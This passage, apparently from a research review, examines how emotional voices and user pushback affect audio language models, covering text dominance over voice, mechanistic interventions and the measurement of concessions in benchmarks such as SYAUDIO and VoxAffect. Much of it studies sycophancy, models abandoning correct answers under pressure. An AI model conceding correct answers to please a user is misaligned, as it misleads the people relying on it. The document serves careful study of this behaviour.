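The systems seem to fail partly because some scenarios don't state how the voice should affect the decision. On calls with an emotional voice, the four leading systems gained 0.33 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the scenario included such a rule, and nothing when it didn't. Adding the missing rule raised the scores of both models Mangla tried it on. The type of emotion also mattered. After correctly identifying a caller's panic or similar alarm, the leading systems still did what the words suggested in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for quieter states such as confusion or resignation. Mangla counts anger at the agent among the quieter states, but there were few such calls and the right response to them was debatable.

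The recordings are a weak point because an automatic judge approved most of them without a human check, and it agreed with human listeners on only a third of the 61 clips where Mangla compared the two. Still, Mangla's results make it hard to argue that systems always follow the words over the voice. Some do act on the voice, particularly when the prompt makes it relevant.

### A false label in the prompt

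*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) examines how words override a voice inside the model, using 3,594 items about emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm. The conflicting words are a written claim in the prompt. For a happy recording, the prompt might state that the speaker is angry, ask for the emotion, and warn that the description may not match the audio. This conflict differs from a speaker saying "I'm happy" in a sad voice, because the model has to choose between a voice and someone else's description of it.

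Banerjee and colleagues tested six models (Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN, DeSTA2.5-Audio, Audex, Phi-4-multimodal and Baichuan-Omni-1.5). The mean text-dominance rate, the share of conflicting items on which a model followed the claim in the prompt, was 0.78, or 0.86 without the sarcasm items. The average excludes SALMONN, which they had scored by an earlier method. For emotion and speaker identity, moving the claim within the prompt made little difference for most models, so those models weren't simply following whatever came last.

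This average mixes text dominance with failure to recognise emotion from audio. Phi-4 followed the false emotion label 93 per cent of the time, but it identified only 13.5 per cent of emotions from audio alone, when guessing would give 12.5 per cent, so the label had almost nothing to override. Audex and Qwen2-Audio are better examples of text dominance, because they identified 61 and 54 per cent of emotions from audio alone and still followed the false label almost every time.

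### Blocking the claim

Banerjee and colleagues studied the mechanism only in Qwen2-Audio. They first checked that information about the voice reaches the language model. A linear probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from encoder layer 13 onwards, and the projector preserved this information. But they report no such probe for emotion, which is harder to decode, so the gender result doesn't show that emotion is preserved equally well. The 54 per cent accuracy from audio alone is better evidence that some information about emotion reaches the language model.

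Attribution patching, which estimates influence from gradients, gave the text a total influence of 3.29 and the audio 0.18, a ratio of about 18 to 1. These estimates can be well off for individual components, but the errors would have to be very large to reverse that ratio. On the emotion items, the log-odds of the voice's emotion against the claimed one were about −7.3, or odds of roughly 1,500 to 1 in favour of the claimed emotion.

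Banerjee and colleagues next used attention knockout, which sets the attention weight αᵢⱼ to zero for chosen positions and layers so that position i cannot receive information directly from position j. They blocked attention to the tokens of the false claim.

In a multiple-choice test, the model followed the claim 98 per cent of the time, whether or not the answer position was blocked from attending to the claim in all 32 layers. The claim still reaches the answer position indirectly, because the question and answer options come after the claim and their tokens can absorb its content and pass it on.

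Banerjee and colleagues then let the model describe the speaker freely and prevented every generated token from attending to the claim. The table gives the results for emotion.

| Layers blocked | Names the false emotion | Names the true emotion | Accuracy when claim and voice agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Middle (10–21) | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Late | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
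| All | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Blocking the middle layers greatly reduced text dominance without lowering accuracy on items where the claim was true. For speaker identity, the same block cut the rate of text dominance from 1.00 to 0.43. Each condition had only about thirty items, so the 0.375 is imprecise (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.57). The emotional recordings came from RAVDESS, a dataset of acted speech, where the emotions are probably more distinct than in conversation.

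The multiple-choice test did not show this effect because the model answers from a single position, after many question and option tokens already contain copies of the claim. Blocking that position leaves those copies in place. A free description has no option tokens, and the block applies again to each new token. If the model abandoned Canberra, it would also do so over the course of a free reply, so a multiple-choice test could give the wrong impression of which interventions would prevent it.

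Banerjee and colleagues write that the effect appears only in free generation, but their results partly contradict this. When they blocked every position after the claim in the multiple-choice test, the share of answers matching the voice rose from 0 to 53 per cent. But this intervention was much cruder, since the model's accuracy on a basic control task also fell from 100 to 37 per cent.

It is also a little puzzling that the free-generation block works so well, since the question's tokens can still pass the claim along. When the prompt contained the claim but no recording, the block left the model's accuracy unchanged at 57 per cent, so the tokens apparently do pass it along. The relay explanation fits the multiple-choice results better than the free-generation results.

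### Strengthening the audio

Another approach is to strengthen the audio instead of weakening the text. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this, developed using conflicts about facts. For example, a transcript might describe some railway stations as closed while the recording describes them as open. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70 per cent of the time when the text came last, and about half the time when the recording came last.

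Cho and colleagues located the components most important for processing the text and replaced their activity with its average. In conflicts over adjectives, the share of answers that followed the recording rose from 33 to 82 per cent. They infer that the text pathway actively suppresses the audio. But the test allowed only two answers, so weakening the evidence for one would favour the other even if text and audio merely competed.

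To strengthen the audio, back-patching runs the model twice. The first run saves the hidden states of the audio tokens at a late layer, and the second inserts them at an earlier layer, so the later layers receive audio that the model has already processed. In Qwen2-Audio, back-patching raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 0.30 to 0.46, averaged over eight languages. The gain in English was smaller, at 0.10.

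When Banerjee and colleagues tried back-patching on emotional conflicts, their best setting closed only 12 per cent of the gap in log-odds between the claim and the voice. Multiplying the audio vectors by up to five didn't help either, and at a factor of five the model could barely do the task. These results may suggest that a different mechanism handles emotional conflicts, but they don't establish it.

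To check this, Banerjee and colleagues repeated Cho and colleagues' original task with 300 English items. Back-patching failed there too, raising the share of answers that followed the recording only from 20.7 to 21.3 per cent. It corrected 14 answers and spoiled 12. Banerjee and colleagues had used a different speech synthesiser, and layer settings that Cho and colleagues had tuned on their own recordings. Either could explain the failure. Since the method didn't work in this setup even on the conflicts it was designed for, its failure on emotion is not evidence of a different mechanism. Cho and colleagues did not test emotion, so it is still unknown whether the same components are responsible for both kinds of text dominance.

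## What counts as a concession

A concession, as in premise 3, means giving up a correct answer when the user applies pressure but offers no new evidence. For example, a model concedes if it changes its answer for Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney after the user angrily asks "are you sure?" A model that retreats to "I'm not certain" also gives up the answer, but an experiment should count this separately because the model hasn't told the user anything false.

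An answer change is any difference between a model's answers in two turns or two conditions, whatever the cause. The term is much broader than "concession", and researchers can easily mistake other answer changes for concessions.

### Changes that only look like concessions

Some answers change for reasons unrelated to the user, even without random sampling. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six small open text models, always taking the most probable answer. The models dropped 10.3 per cent of their correct answers when the prompt only asked them to double-check, and 19.7 per cent after six lines of neutral reminders to review the question.

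A model may also change a wrong answer to a right one. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark in which a scripted user disputes answers about mathematics and medicine, counts changes in both directions as sycophancy (siding with the user at the expense of the truth). In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) reran SycEval's protocol on 400 questions, then read 20 exchanges that SycEval's method had flagged as sycophantic but their own judge had not. Nine were valid corrections. In the other 11, the model had kept its correct answer and the automatic grader had misread a change of wording. A correction can also coincide with an emotional voice. On one VoxAffect question, Luo and colleagues found that the model MiMo-2.6-Flash answered wrongly when the voice was neutral and correctly when the same words sounded frustrated.

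With speech, the model may simply mishear. If an angry user repeats the question and the model hears "Austria" for "Australia", it will answer Vienna, which is correct for the question it heard. Wu and Lee (2026), in *ASR for Affective Speech*, measured Qwen2-Audio's word error rate at about 1.6 per cent on LibriSpeech, a corpus of people reading books aloud, and between 3.7 and 9.4 per cent on sentences from the same corpus spoken by three emotional speech synthesisers. Most of the errors substituted one word for another. This comparison mixes the effect of emotion with that of synthesis, so it can't show how much anger contributes. *BERSting at the Screams* (2025) also mentions earlier tests in which neutral speech wasn't always the easiest to recognise. A simple precaution is to have the model transcribe every recording and discard pairs whose transcripts differ.

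An unsure model can have a good reason to defer. Suppose it gives its own answer a 55 per cent chance of being right, there is one alternative, and a user who is right 70 per cent of the time prefers the alternative. The odds in favour of the model's answer become

(55/45) × (30/70) ≈ 0.52,

which is a probability of about 34 per cent, so the model should switch. If it had started at 99 per cent, it would end at about 98 and should keep its answer. A user's opinion is thus a little evidence in itself, and how much it should matter depends on how sure the model was.

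Models do switch more often when they are unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, put each question to seven text models 50 or 100 times and computed the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a. H is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if the runs split evenly between two answers. The researchers then suggested a new, wrong option. On economics questions, the models switched to it 10.1 per cent of the time on average when H was 0, and 37.6 per cent when H was above 0. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7.0 and 77.2 per cent. The difference was smaller on medical diagnosis, at 29.0 against 39.6 per cent. Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the first answer was correct, so their rates include switches from one wrong answer to another.

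A model can change its tone without changing its answer. "I'm sorry, I can see this is frustrating, but the capital is Canberra" concedes nothing, yet some graders would mark it down. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write pairs of replies to 50 users who wanted advice or support. Both replies opened with the same sympathetic sentence, but one reached the conclusion that the evidence supported and the other just flattered the user. ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy, treats emotional validation as a sign of sycophancy, and its validation scorer flagged all 50 sound replies and 48 of the 50 flattering ones.

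Confusing sycophancy with empathy can also lead developers to the wrong remedy. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to prioritise accuracy, its rate of sycophantic failures fell from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent, but its rate of failure to respond properly to users' feelings rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. An angry voice invites an apology more than a typed message does, so tests of emotional voices should score the answer and the tone separately.

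### The concession rate and its baseline

Let a₁ and a₂ be the model's first and second answers, and t the correct one. The raw concession rate is

C = P(a₂ ≠ t | a₁ = t, challenge).

The condition a₁ = t excludes corrections. It doesn't exclude changes that would have happened anyway, so the experiment also needs a second turn without pressure:

C_net = P(a₂ ≠ t | a₁ = t, challenge) − P(a₂ ≠ t | a₁ = t, neutral turn).

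In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves and measured how often the model abandoned it. Their neutral turn was the remark "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening". After that remark alone, an early training checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B abandoned the verdict with probability 0.46. Finished models tend to change their verdicts less often, but this baseline rate can still be large.

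Both branches should continue from the same first answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did this with eleven commercial text models, replaying each conversation with and without the user's challenge and keeping everything else identical. Each branch also needs many samples. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, point out that a model that gives way in 20 per cent of its replies will appear never to give way if the researcher looks only at its most likely reply. They drew 20 replies per question.

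Concession rates are comparable only if the formatting instructions stay in the same place. Gupta and colleagues took an instruction to reply with a single letter out of the challenge and put it in the original question. On the same 36 questions, one model then gave up correct answers 19.0 percentage points more often and another 7.8 points less often, though the second change could be due to chance.

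For emotional speech, the neutral remark needs both an angry and a calm version. The effect of anger on concessions is then C_net(angry) − C_net(calm). Anger is arguably a form of pressure in itself, so an angry remark may never be neutral, and it is best to report the raw rates as well.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose a model answers 200 two-choice questions and gets 100 right, and the user then challenges every answer.

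| Invented results | Calm challenge | Angry challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers abandoned (of 100) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong answers corrected (of 100) | 20 | 26 |
| Correct in the end (of 200) | 110 | 110 |

The first row alone suggests that anger makes the model give in to the user at the expense of the truth. But the angry voice also produced six more corrections, and the final number of correct answers is the same. The six extra points therefore look like general instability. If anger made the model defer to error in particular, the first row would rise more than the second, so a useful check is

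(16 − 10) − (26 − 20) = 0.

A neutral remark in each voice would test this reading. If 5 correct answers became wrong after the calm remark and 11 after the angry one, C_net would be 5 per cent in both voices. This would mean that anger had made the model's answers less stable without making the challenge any more effective.

The comparison is harder with four options, because a model that switches at random from a wrong answer picks the right one only a third of the time. Six extra corrections would then take about 18 extra switches. Equal rises can also come from a mix of processes, such as caving on some questions and rechecking others.

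Huang and Zhang observed both processes in arithmetic problems. Under most of the civil challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation, and 85 to 94 per cent of those replies reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new work. When a user stated the opposite answer, it abandoned correct answers about 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones. A flip rate would not distinguish between these two behaviours.

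### Asking "are you sure?" and naming a wrong answer

"Are you sure?" only casts doubt on the model's answer, Canberra, but "I think it's Sydney" also gives the model an alternative. SycEval compared objections made before the model's answer with objections made after it, but in the two mildest versions only the earlier objection named an answer, so those comparisons did not isolate the effect of timing. When Gupta and colleagues added a named answer to the later objection, the share of replies that matched that answer rose by 14 to 50 points, depending on the model and the form of the objection.

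This rise means different things for different models. Naming an answer made Qwen2.5-3B give up correct answers more often (43.5 per cent of the time, up from 18.5) and accept many more corrections. Qwen3-4B almost never gave up a correct answer (2.0 per cent of the time without a named answer and 1.0 per cent with one), but it accepted corrections 42.4 per cent of the time, up from 13.8. A single pooled rate would make Qwen3-4B look more sycophantic for accepting valid corrections.

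Models also differ in which kind of challenge affects them more. Huang and Zhang found almost no correlation (−0.01) between models' rankings when the user stated the opposite view and their rankings when the user only disputed the answer. A fairly confident opposing opinion shifted GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38.1 points, and a hedged challenge shifted them by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. These were moral judgements without an agreed correct answer, so the figures measure answer changes, not concessions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models (2026)* reports that pushback without content was the weakest form of pressure for two text models, but about as effective as a stated wrong opinion for Llama 3.1 8B (38.6 against 32.8 per cent).

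Naming an answer can change a model's response even when the answer isn't attributed to a user. Hu and Qu inserted the line "The answer is B" six times without identifying a speaker, where B was the model's most likely mistake. The models dropped 66.5 per cent of their correct answers. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered this to 57.4 per cent, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4 per cent. When the lines named an option that didn't exist, the rate was only 15.2 per cent. The models dropped 25.7 per cent of their correct answers even when the repeated line named the correct answer, so extra text can disrupt an answer that it supports.

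An experiment on emotional voices is easier to interpret if the user only asks "are you sure?", because suggesting a specific wrong answer could sway the model so much that the tone of voice makes little further difference.

### SYAUDIO

*Hearing is Believing?* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SYAUDIO, the main benchmark of sycophancy in audio language models. It consists of 4,319 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 1,319 are arithmetic problems and 1,000 are moral scenarios, all read aloud by a speech synthesiser. The other 2,000 come from two existing benchmarks, one testing perception of speech, music and environmental sounds, and the other harder reasoning about audio.

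Yao and colleagues tested five models under six kinds of pressure. In the first three, the user rejects the model's first answer, with wording that ranges from mild ("I wonder if there is a more suitable answer") to strong ("I strongly reject your answer"). In the fourth, the user says the answer seems incorrect and asks "Are you sure about it?" In the fifth, the user hesitantly suggests an answer. In the sixth, called mimicry, the user includes an answer in the original request, which reads "Analyze the provided audio about" followed by that answer.

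The benchmark has two scores. The Misleading Susceptibility Score (MSS) is the share of correct first answers that the model changes, and the Correction Receptiveness Score (CRS) is the share of wrong first answers that become correct:

MSS = P(a₂ ≠ a₁ | a₁ = t), CRS = P(a₂ = t | a₁ ≠ t).

MSS equals the raw concession rate C, except under mimicry, where the user never challenges an answer the model has given. The table shows MSS and then CRS, as percentages, for the "are you sure?" challenge. The questions were audio, but the challenge was text.

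| Model | Audio reasoning | Audio perception | Arithmetic | Ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio | 38.1 / 20.0 | 23.6 / 21.5 | 37.0 / 29.9 | 38.4 / 15.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.2 / 9.3 | 5.0 / 4.2 | 20.6 / 7.9 | 4.9 / 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 14.5 / 16.4 | 7.5 / 14.0 | 3.4 / 34.9 | 7.5 / 12.3 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 16.6 / 23.9 | 19.4 / 23.8 | 1.9 / 25.3 | 11.8 / 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5 / 21.1 | 11.0 / 19.6 | 1.3 / 6.4 | 9.7 / 20.5 |

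The models differ a lot, and they change their answers least where they are most accurate. Gemini got 96 per cent of the arithmetic right at first and then abandoned hardly any of those answers. Mimicry had the largest effect, with an average MSS of 38.6 per cent, compared with 14.7 for "are you sure?" and 20.6 for a suggested answer. When a model changed its choice after a suggested or built-in answer, it usually switched to that answer. The lowest match rate, 31 per cent for GPT-4o mini on arithmetic, is about what a random choice among the three wrong options would give, but it comes from only 16 changed answers.

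None of SYAUDIO's six conditions is a neutral second turn, so it can't separate concessions from answers that would have changed without pressure. Qwen2-Audio's answers seem very unstable. On the ethics questions, it changed 56 per cent of its correct answers after the mildest rejection and 39 per cent after the strongest, though stronger pressure should change more answers. It had answered only 31.5 per cent of the questions correctly at first, and guessing would give 25 per cent. If its answers were either reliably correct or random guesses among the four options, about seven in ten of its correct answers were lucky guesses, which it had little basis for keeping.

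The correction score (CRS) for suggested answers has a different problem. When the model's first answer was wrong, the user was supposed to suggest the right one, but the published prompt has the user say "I don't think the answer is" followed by the correct answer. If Yao and colleagues used this prompt as printed, a low CRS here partly reflects models following bad advice.

They also compared typed and spoken challenges, using three models on the arithmetic and ethics questions. Average MSS across the six kinds of pressure was 14.1 per cent with everything in text, 18.5 with a spoken question and a typed challenge, and 41.5 with both spoken. A spoken challenge may exert more pressure, but random guessing would more simply explain Qwen2-Audio's scores. With everything spoken, its MSS was 80 per cent and its CRS 26 per cent, close to the 75 and 25 expected from a model that ignored the conversation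 and picked one of four options at random. The rises for Gemini (from 4.1 to 20.5) and GPT-4o mini (from 6.4 to 23.9) are better evidence that speech matters. The synthetic voice is probably not the cause, since recordings of 100 arithmetic questions by three people gave very similar scores in the two models tested.

SYAUDIO comes closest to testing how a challenge sounds when it varies speech rate. Yao and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio and GPT-4o mini with user challenges synthesised at half, one and one and a half times normal speed. Averaged over 48 combinations of model, dataset and type of pressure, slow speech lowered MSS by 4.8 points and raised CRS by 2.8, while fast speech raised MSS by 1.7 points and lowered CRS by 1.6. Unlike in the invented example, the two scores moved in opposite directions, so fast speech made the final answers slightly worse. But between 15 and 31 per cent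 of the combinations departed from this pattern, and the overall correlation between speed and MSS was 0.12, which is not statistically significant.

Some of the underlying scores are also hard to reconcile. For GPT-4o mini on arithmetic, the normal-speed results fit a sample of 100 questions with three wrong first answers. A CRS based on three answers can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, but the fast condition includes scores of 0.84 and 28.97. If the conditions used different questions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

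SYAUDIO didn't vary vocal emotion, and Yao and colleagues leave assertive prosody to future work. Background noise, the other acoustic property SYAUDIO varied, had no consistent effect.

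## Whether an emotional voice changes answers

An emotional voice might affect a model's answer even when nobody challenges the model. Someone who sounds impatient when asking for the capital of Australia could get a worse answer than someone who asks calmly. That would show that tone of voice can influence a factual answer, though it wouldn't be a concession, because the model has no earlier answer to give up. Luo and colleagues tested eight models for this effect with VoxAffect, their set of matched recordings.

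### How VoxAffect separates words from voice

VoxAffect has 353 tasks from four benchmarks: multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), instructions with strict formatting rules (IFEval) and mathematics problems (MATH-500). Each task has four recordings, one for each combination of neutral or frustrated wording and neutral or frustrated voice, for a total of 1,412 clips. In one mathematics problem, the frustrated wording includes "handle it properly this time". The four clips for each task have the same speaker and the same correct answer.

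A language model wrote the frustrated wording. Luo and colleagues started with 400 tasks and dropped 47 whose rewrites had lost something the listener needed, such as an answer option. A speech synthesiser then read the scripts in 55 voices. The instructions for the frustrated voice included "strongly frustrated" and "emotionally intense", but the resulting speech was much milder. One emotion recogniser rated the frustrated voice higher in arousal for 76 per cent of pairs, though the average difference was small (0.548 against 0.512). A second recogniser classified 82 per cent of the frustrated-voice clips as neutral.

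People could hear the frustration, but not reliably. Ten listeners judged whether the speaker sounded frustrated in 15-second excerpts with neutral wording. They said yes for 56 per cent of the frustrated-voice excerpts and 25 per cent of the neutral-voice ones. Overall, 65.3 per cent of their judgements were correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Perceived or not, changed or not

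A model whose accuracy doesn't change when the speaker sounds frustrated may be robust to frustration or may have failed to detect it. Luo and colleagues therefore ran every model on every clip twice, once to do the task and once to label the tone of voice as neutral or frustrated, with an instruction to ignore the words. Together, the two results place each model in one of four regimes.

| | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy changed |
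| --- | --- | --- |
| Frustration perceived | Genuine robustness | Affect-driven drift |
| Frustration not perceived | Unperceived invariance | Unperceived sensitivity |

Luo and colleagues count a model as perceiving the frustrated voice if that voice raises its rate of "frustrated" labels by more than 10 percentage points. They based this threshold on the ten human listeners, nine of whom showed a rise of 26 to 38 points and one a rise of 8. They count accuracy as changed if it shifts by more than 5 points and the 95 per cent interval for the shift excludes zero. They apply the same rules to frustrated wording.

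The next table shows the effect of the frustrated voice when the wording is neutral. The last column comes from a separate check with strongly acted anger from RAVDESS.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral voice (%) | Change with frustrated voice (points, 95% interval) | Frustrated voice labelled frustrated (%) | Acted anger labelled frustrated (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.2 | +0.6 (−2.0 to 3.2) | 0.8 | 91.7 |
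| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1 | +3.0 (−0.1 to 6.2) | 1.1 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-2.6-Pro | 76.5 | −0.9 (−4.5 to 2.8) | 1.6 | 95.8 |
| MiMo-2.6-Flash | 71.0 | +7.7 (3.0 to 12.2) | 1.7 | 94.8 |
| Doubao-2.0 | 75.1 | −2.6 (−6.3 to 0.9) | 0.5 | 100.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 64.7 | +1.0 (−3.6 to 5.2) | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 31.3 | −0.6 (−4.2 to 3.3) | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| MiMo-Audio | 22.5 | −2.0 (−5.7 to 1.8) | 3.1 | 96.9 |

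In seven of the eight models, the frustrated voice had no detectable effect on accuracy. But none of the models detected the frustration. They labelled at most 3.1 per cent of the frustrated-voice clips as frustrated, and they were right 48 to 50 per cent of the time on the excerpts that the listeners judged. Gemini 3.8 Flash did no better when it received both versions of a task and had to pick the more frustrated one. It was right half the time and chose the second clip in 94 per cent of trials.

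Most of the models can detect an angry voice when the anger is strong enough. Seven of them each labelled between 73 and 100 per cent of the acted-anger clips "frustrated", and no model gave that label to a neutral RAVDESS clip. However, the acted-anger clips contain only the two stock RAVDESS sentences, with no task to solve, so VoxAffect doesn't show whether anger strong enough for a model to detect changes its answers.

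Seven models therefore show unperceived invariance to the frustrated voice, and MiMo-2.6-Flash shows unperceived sensitivity. Luo and colleagues classify all eight as genuinely robust to frustrated wording. When the wording was frustrated and the voice neutral, the models labelled 40 to 75 per cent of clips frustrated, and their accuracy changed by between −3.9 and +2.6 points. Those labels were wrong, because the models were told to judge only the voice (another case of text dominance), but they show that the models detected the frustration in the words.

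"Genuine robustness" is a generous description of some of these results. The rule treats a model as unchanged unless there is evidence of a change, so an imprecise measurement makes a model more likely to pass. For Doubao-2.0, the interval for frustrated wording runs from a loss of 7.8 points to no change. If the rule instead required the whole interval to lie within 5 points of zero, five of the eight models would pass for wording and only three for voice.

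Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. With neutral wording, MiMo-2.6-Flash got 36 tasks right only in the frustrated voice and 13 right only in the neutral voice. If there had been 25 of each, its accuracy would have been the same in both voices, even though 50 tasks switched between right and wrong. This matters for premise 3 because an average can hide concessions when corrections offset them.

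### The model that improved

The gain of 7.7 points for MiMo-2.6-Flash is probably not due to chance, because it appeared in all four benchmarks and remained significant after correction for the study's 24 comparisons. But it doesn't seem to be a general response to frustration. With frustrated wording, the model's accuracy was 70.5 per cent in the frustrated voice, compared with 73.7 per cent in the neutral one.

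Nobody has explained the improvement. The frustrated voice was usually faster and slightly higher in pitch, and the synthesiser may have pronounced some options or numbers more clearly. Any of these differences could improve a model's answers even if the model has no representation of frustration. The result is good evidence that the sound of a question can change a factual answer, but much weaker evidence that the speaker's emotion can.

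Luo and colleagues also checked for a more apologetic tone by counting phrases such as "sorry" and "I understand" in the replies to the formatting tasks. They found no detectable change in any model with either the frustrated voice or the frustrated wording.

### Why unperceived invariance is not robustness

To call a model robust to frustration is to make a claim about how it behaves when it perceives frustration. Suppose that the voice can affect an answer only through perceived emotion. If the model perceives the emotion in a share π of the clips, and its accuracy on those clips changes by c, the overall change is

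Δ = π · c.

With π = 0.03 and c = −50 points, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 points. An experiment with 353 tasks could easily miss this drop, even though accuracy would fall by 50 points whenever the model detects the frustration. When π is close to zero, Δ provides almost no information about c.

The distinction also matters in practice because developers are training models to attend more closely to tone, which raises π. A model could then move from unperceived invariance to affect-driven drift without any change in how it responds to the frustration it perceives, and testing only its accuracy beforehand would not reveal that risk.

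Luo and colleagues measure perception by asking the model for a label, but a model might represent an emotion without reporting it. Their probes of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio scored 0.67 and 0.69 in the audio encoders, and 0.61 and 0.54 at the answer position. A classifier given just 18 acoustic measurements, such as pitch and loudness, reached 0.67 for both models, so the encoders may hold little beyond those cues. After removing what the measurements and clip length could predict, they still got 0.66 and 0.59 from the middle layers of the language models. The same procedure gave 0.56 in the last layer at Qwen2.5-Omni's answer position, with an interval that extended down to chance.

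In the two open models, the language model receives only a weak signal of the speaker's frustration, and most of it is lost before the model answers. Even less may remain when the prompt doesn't ask about tone. The two models probably stayed accurate because very little information about the frustration got far enough to affect their answers.

Luo and colleagues suggest that models give weight to a frustrated voice only when the words also convey frustration. The clearest case is MiMo-2.6-Pro. The frustrated voice raised its rate of "frustrated" labels from 60.2 to 66.1 per cent with frustrated wording, but only from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent with neutral wording. A simpler explanation may be that the voice pushes the model towards the label about equally in both cases, but the effect is only visible when the wording leaves the model close to evenly split on whether to use the label. The rise from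 60.2 to 66.1 per cent multiplies the odds of the label by about 1.3. With neutral wording, the same multiplication would raise the rate from 0.8 to only 1.0 per cent, less than the 1.6 per cent observed.

### More natural and more expressive voices

VoxAffect covers one mild emotion, in English, from one speech synthesiser, and each conversation ends after a single request. The recordings average about 43 seconds, much longer than a typical challenge. Real frustration in a short turn might be easier or harder to detect.

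In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of real patients talking to an automated clinical agent by telephone. About 59 per cent of the patients' turns were one or two words long. In 30 calls, annotators found 39 one-word turns that sounded frustrated. Given only the transcript, each of the five models flagged 3 or 4 of them. Given the audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 when it was instructed to attend to the delivery, but only 4 when the prompt didn't mention delivery.

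Whether a model notices natural frustration can therefore depend on the prompt. Nobody tells the model to listen for tone in the Canberra conversation, so the 4 out of 39 is the more relevant figure. Three-word challenges such as "are you sure?" do contain usable cues. On turns of two or three words, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 71.9 per cent with audio and 56.2 per cent with the transcript, though there were only 24 such turns. Audio did not help every model, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is also in the VoxAffect study, was 3.5 points less accurate with audio than with the transcript. Michael and colleagues tested only detection, so their results don't show whether a frustrated voice changes answers.

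In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) asked six audio language models whether patients needed surgery. They used voice cloning to produce each of 170 patient cases in 36 voices. Twelve came from speakers who differed in age and gender. The other 24 came from four Expresso speakers, each in six styles: happy, sad, laughing, confused, enunciated and whispered.

The largest differences were between text and audio. DeSTA2.5-Audio recommended surgery in 53.9 per cent of cases when given the text and 88.8 per cent when given the recording, while GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 26.5 to 5.3 per cent. These differences are not effects of emotion, and they may have little to do with voices. When DeSTA2.5-Audio was given automatic transcripts of the recordings, its rate was 26.5 per cent, so even small changes in the text could greatly change its decisions.

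Age also had an effect in several models. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery for 85.3 per cent of patients with young voices and 73.5 per cent of those with old ones. But the older voices were slower and produced more transcription errors, so age isn't the only possible cause. When Tam and Chen asked the model to identify the disease first, the difference reversed, to 23.7 per cent for young voices and 28.2 per cent for old ones.

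Vocal style mattered much less. Only two models' recommendations differed significantly between styles. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended surgery in 0.3 to 1.8 per cent of cases, depending on the style. DeSTA2.5-Audio recommended it in 84.7 per cent of cases with a happy voice and 92.5 per cent with a sad one. Tam and Chen warn against taking the other models' results as evidence of robustness, because most of the models couldn't identify the style. DeSTA2.5-Audio identified it correctly 40.5 per cent of the time, and none of the others exceeded 17 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among six styles. The cloned voices may be part of the reason, since the study checked their intelligibility and sound quality but not whether listeners could still hear the emotion.

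Most of these models again show what VoxAffect calls unperceived invariance. Emotion had the clearest effect on the one model that could recognise the styles, as one would expect if perception comes before drift. But this is a single model, and the study included no neutral recordings of the Expresso speakers, so it can't show whether the happy voice lowered the rate of surgery recommendations or the sad voice raised it. A higher rate also doesn't mean that correct answers became wrong. The results don't support the general conclusion of *MedVoiceBias* that emotional expression amplified the bias.

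Luo and colleagues also cite safety research in which emotional delivery changed whether models refused requests.

With more expressive voices, detection is no longer the main obstacle. Mangla estimated that, for the four leading systems in his tests of voice agents, perfect detection of vocal cues would add 0.04 to their scores on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions about the cues they detected would add 0.28. Describing the caller's delivery in words and stating the relevant rule raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 0.40 to 0.83 on emotional calls that had originally come without a rule. The voice was relevant to the right response in these calls, unlike in a question about a capital city.

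### Emotional wording in text

Researchers have studied emotional wording far more than emotional voices. Language models readily recognise written emotion, so experiments with text almost entirely avoid the problem of a model failing to perceive the emotion. These experiments can't replace experiments with speech, but they give some idea of what a model might do with an emotion it does perceive.

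The largest reported effect on factual accuracy comes from *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026), which tested 18 text models on 900 mathematics and science problems, each rewritten in six emotional tones. Emotional wording lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points compared with the neutral originals, but unemotional paraphrases did not. Turning the emotional versions back into neutral ones recovered most of the loss, so the main cause can't be information lost in the rewriting.

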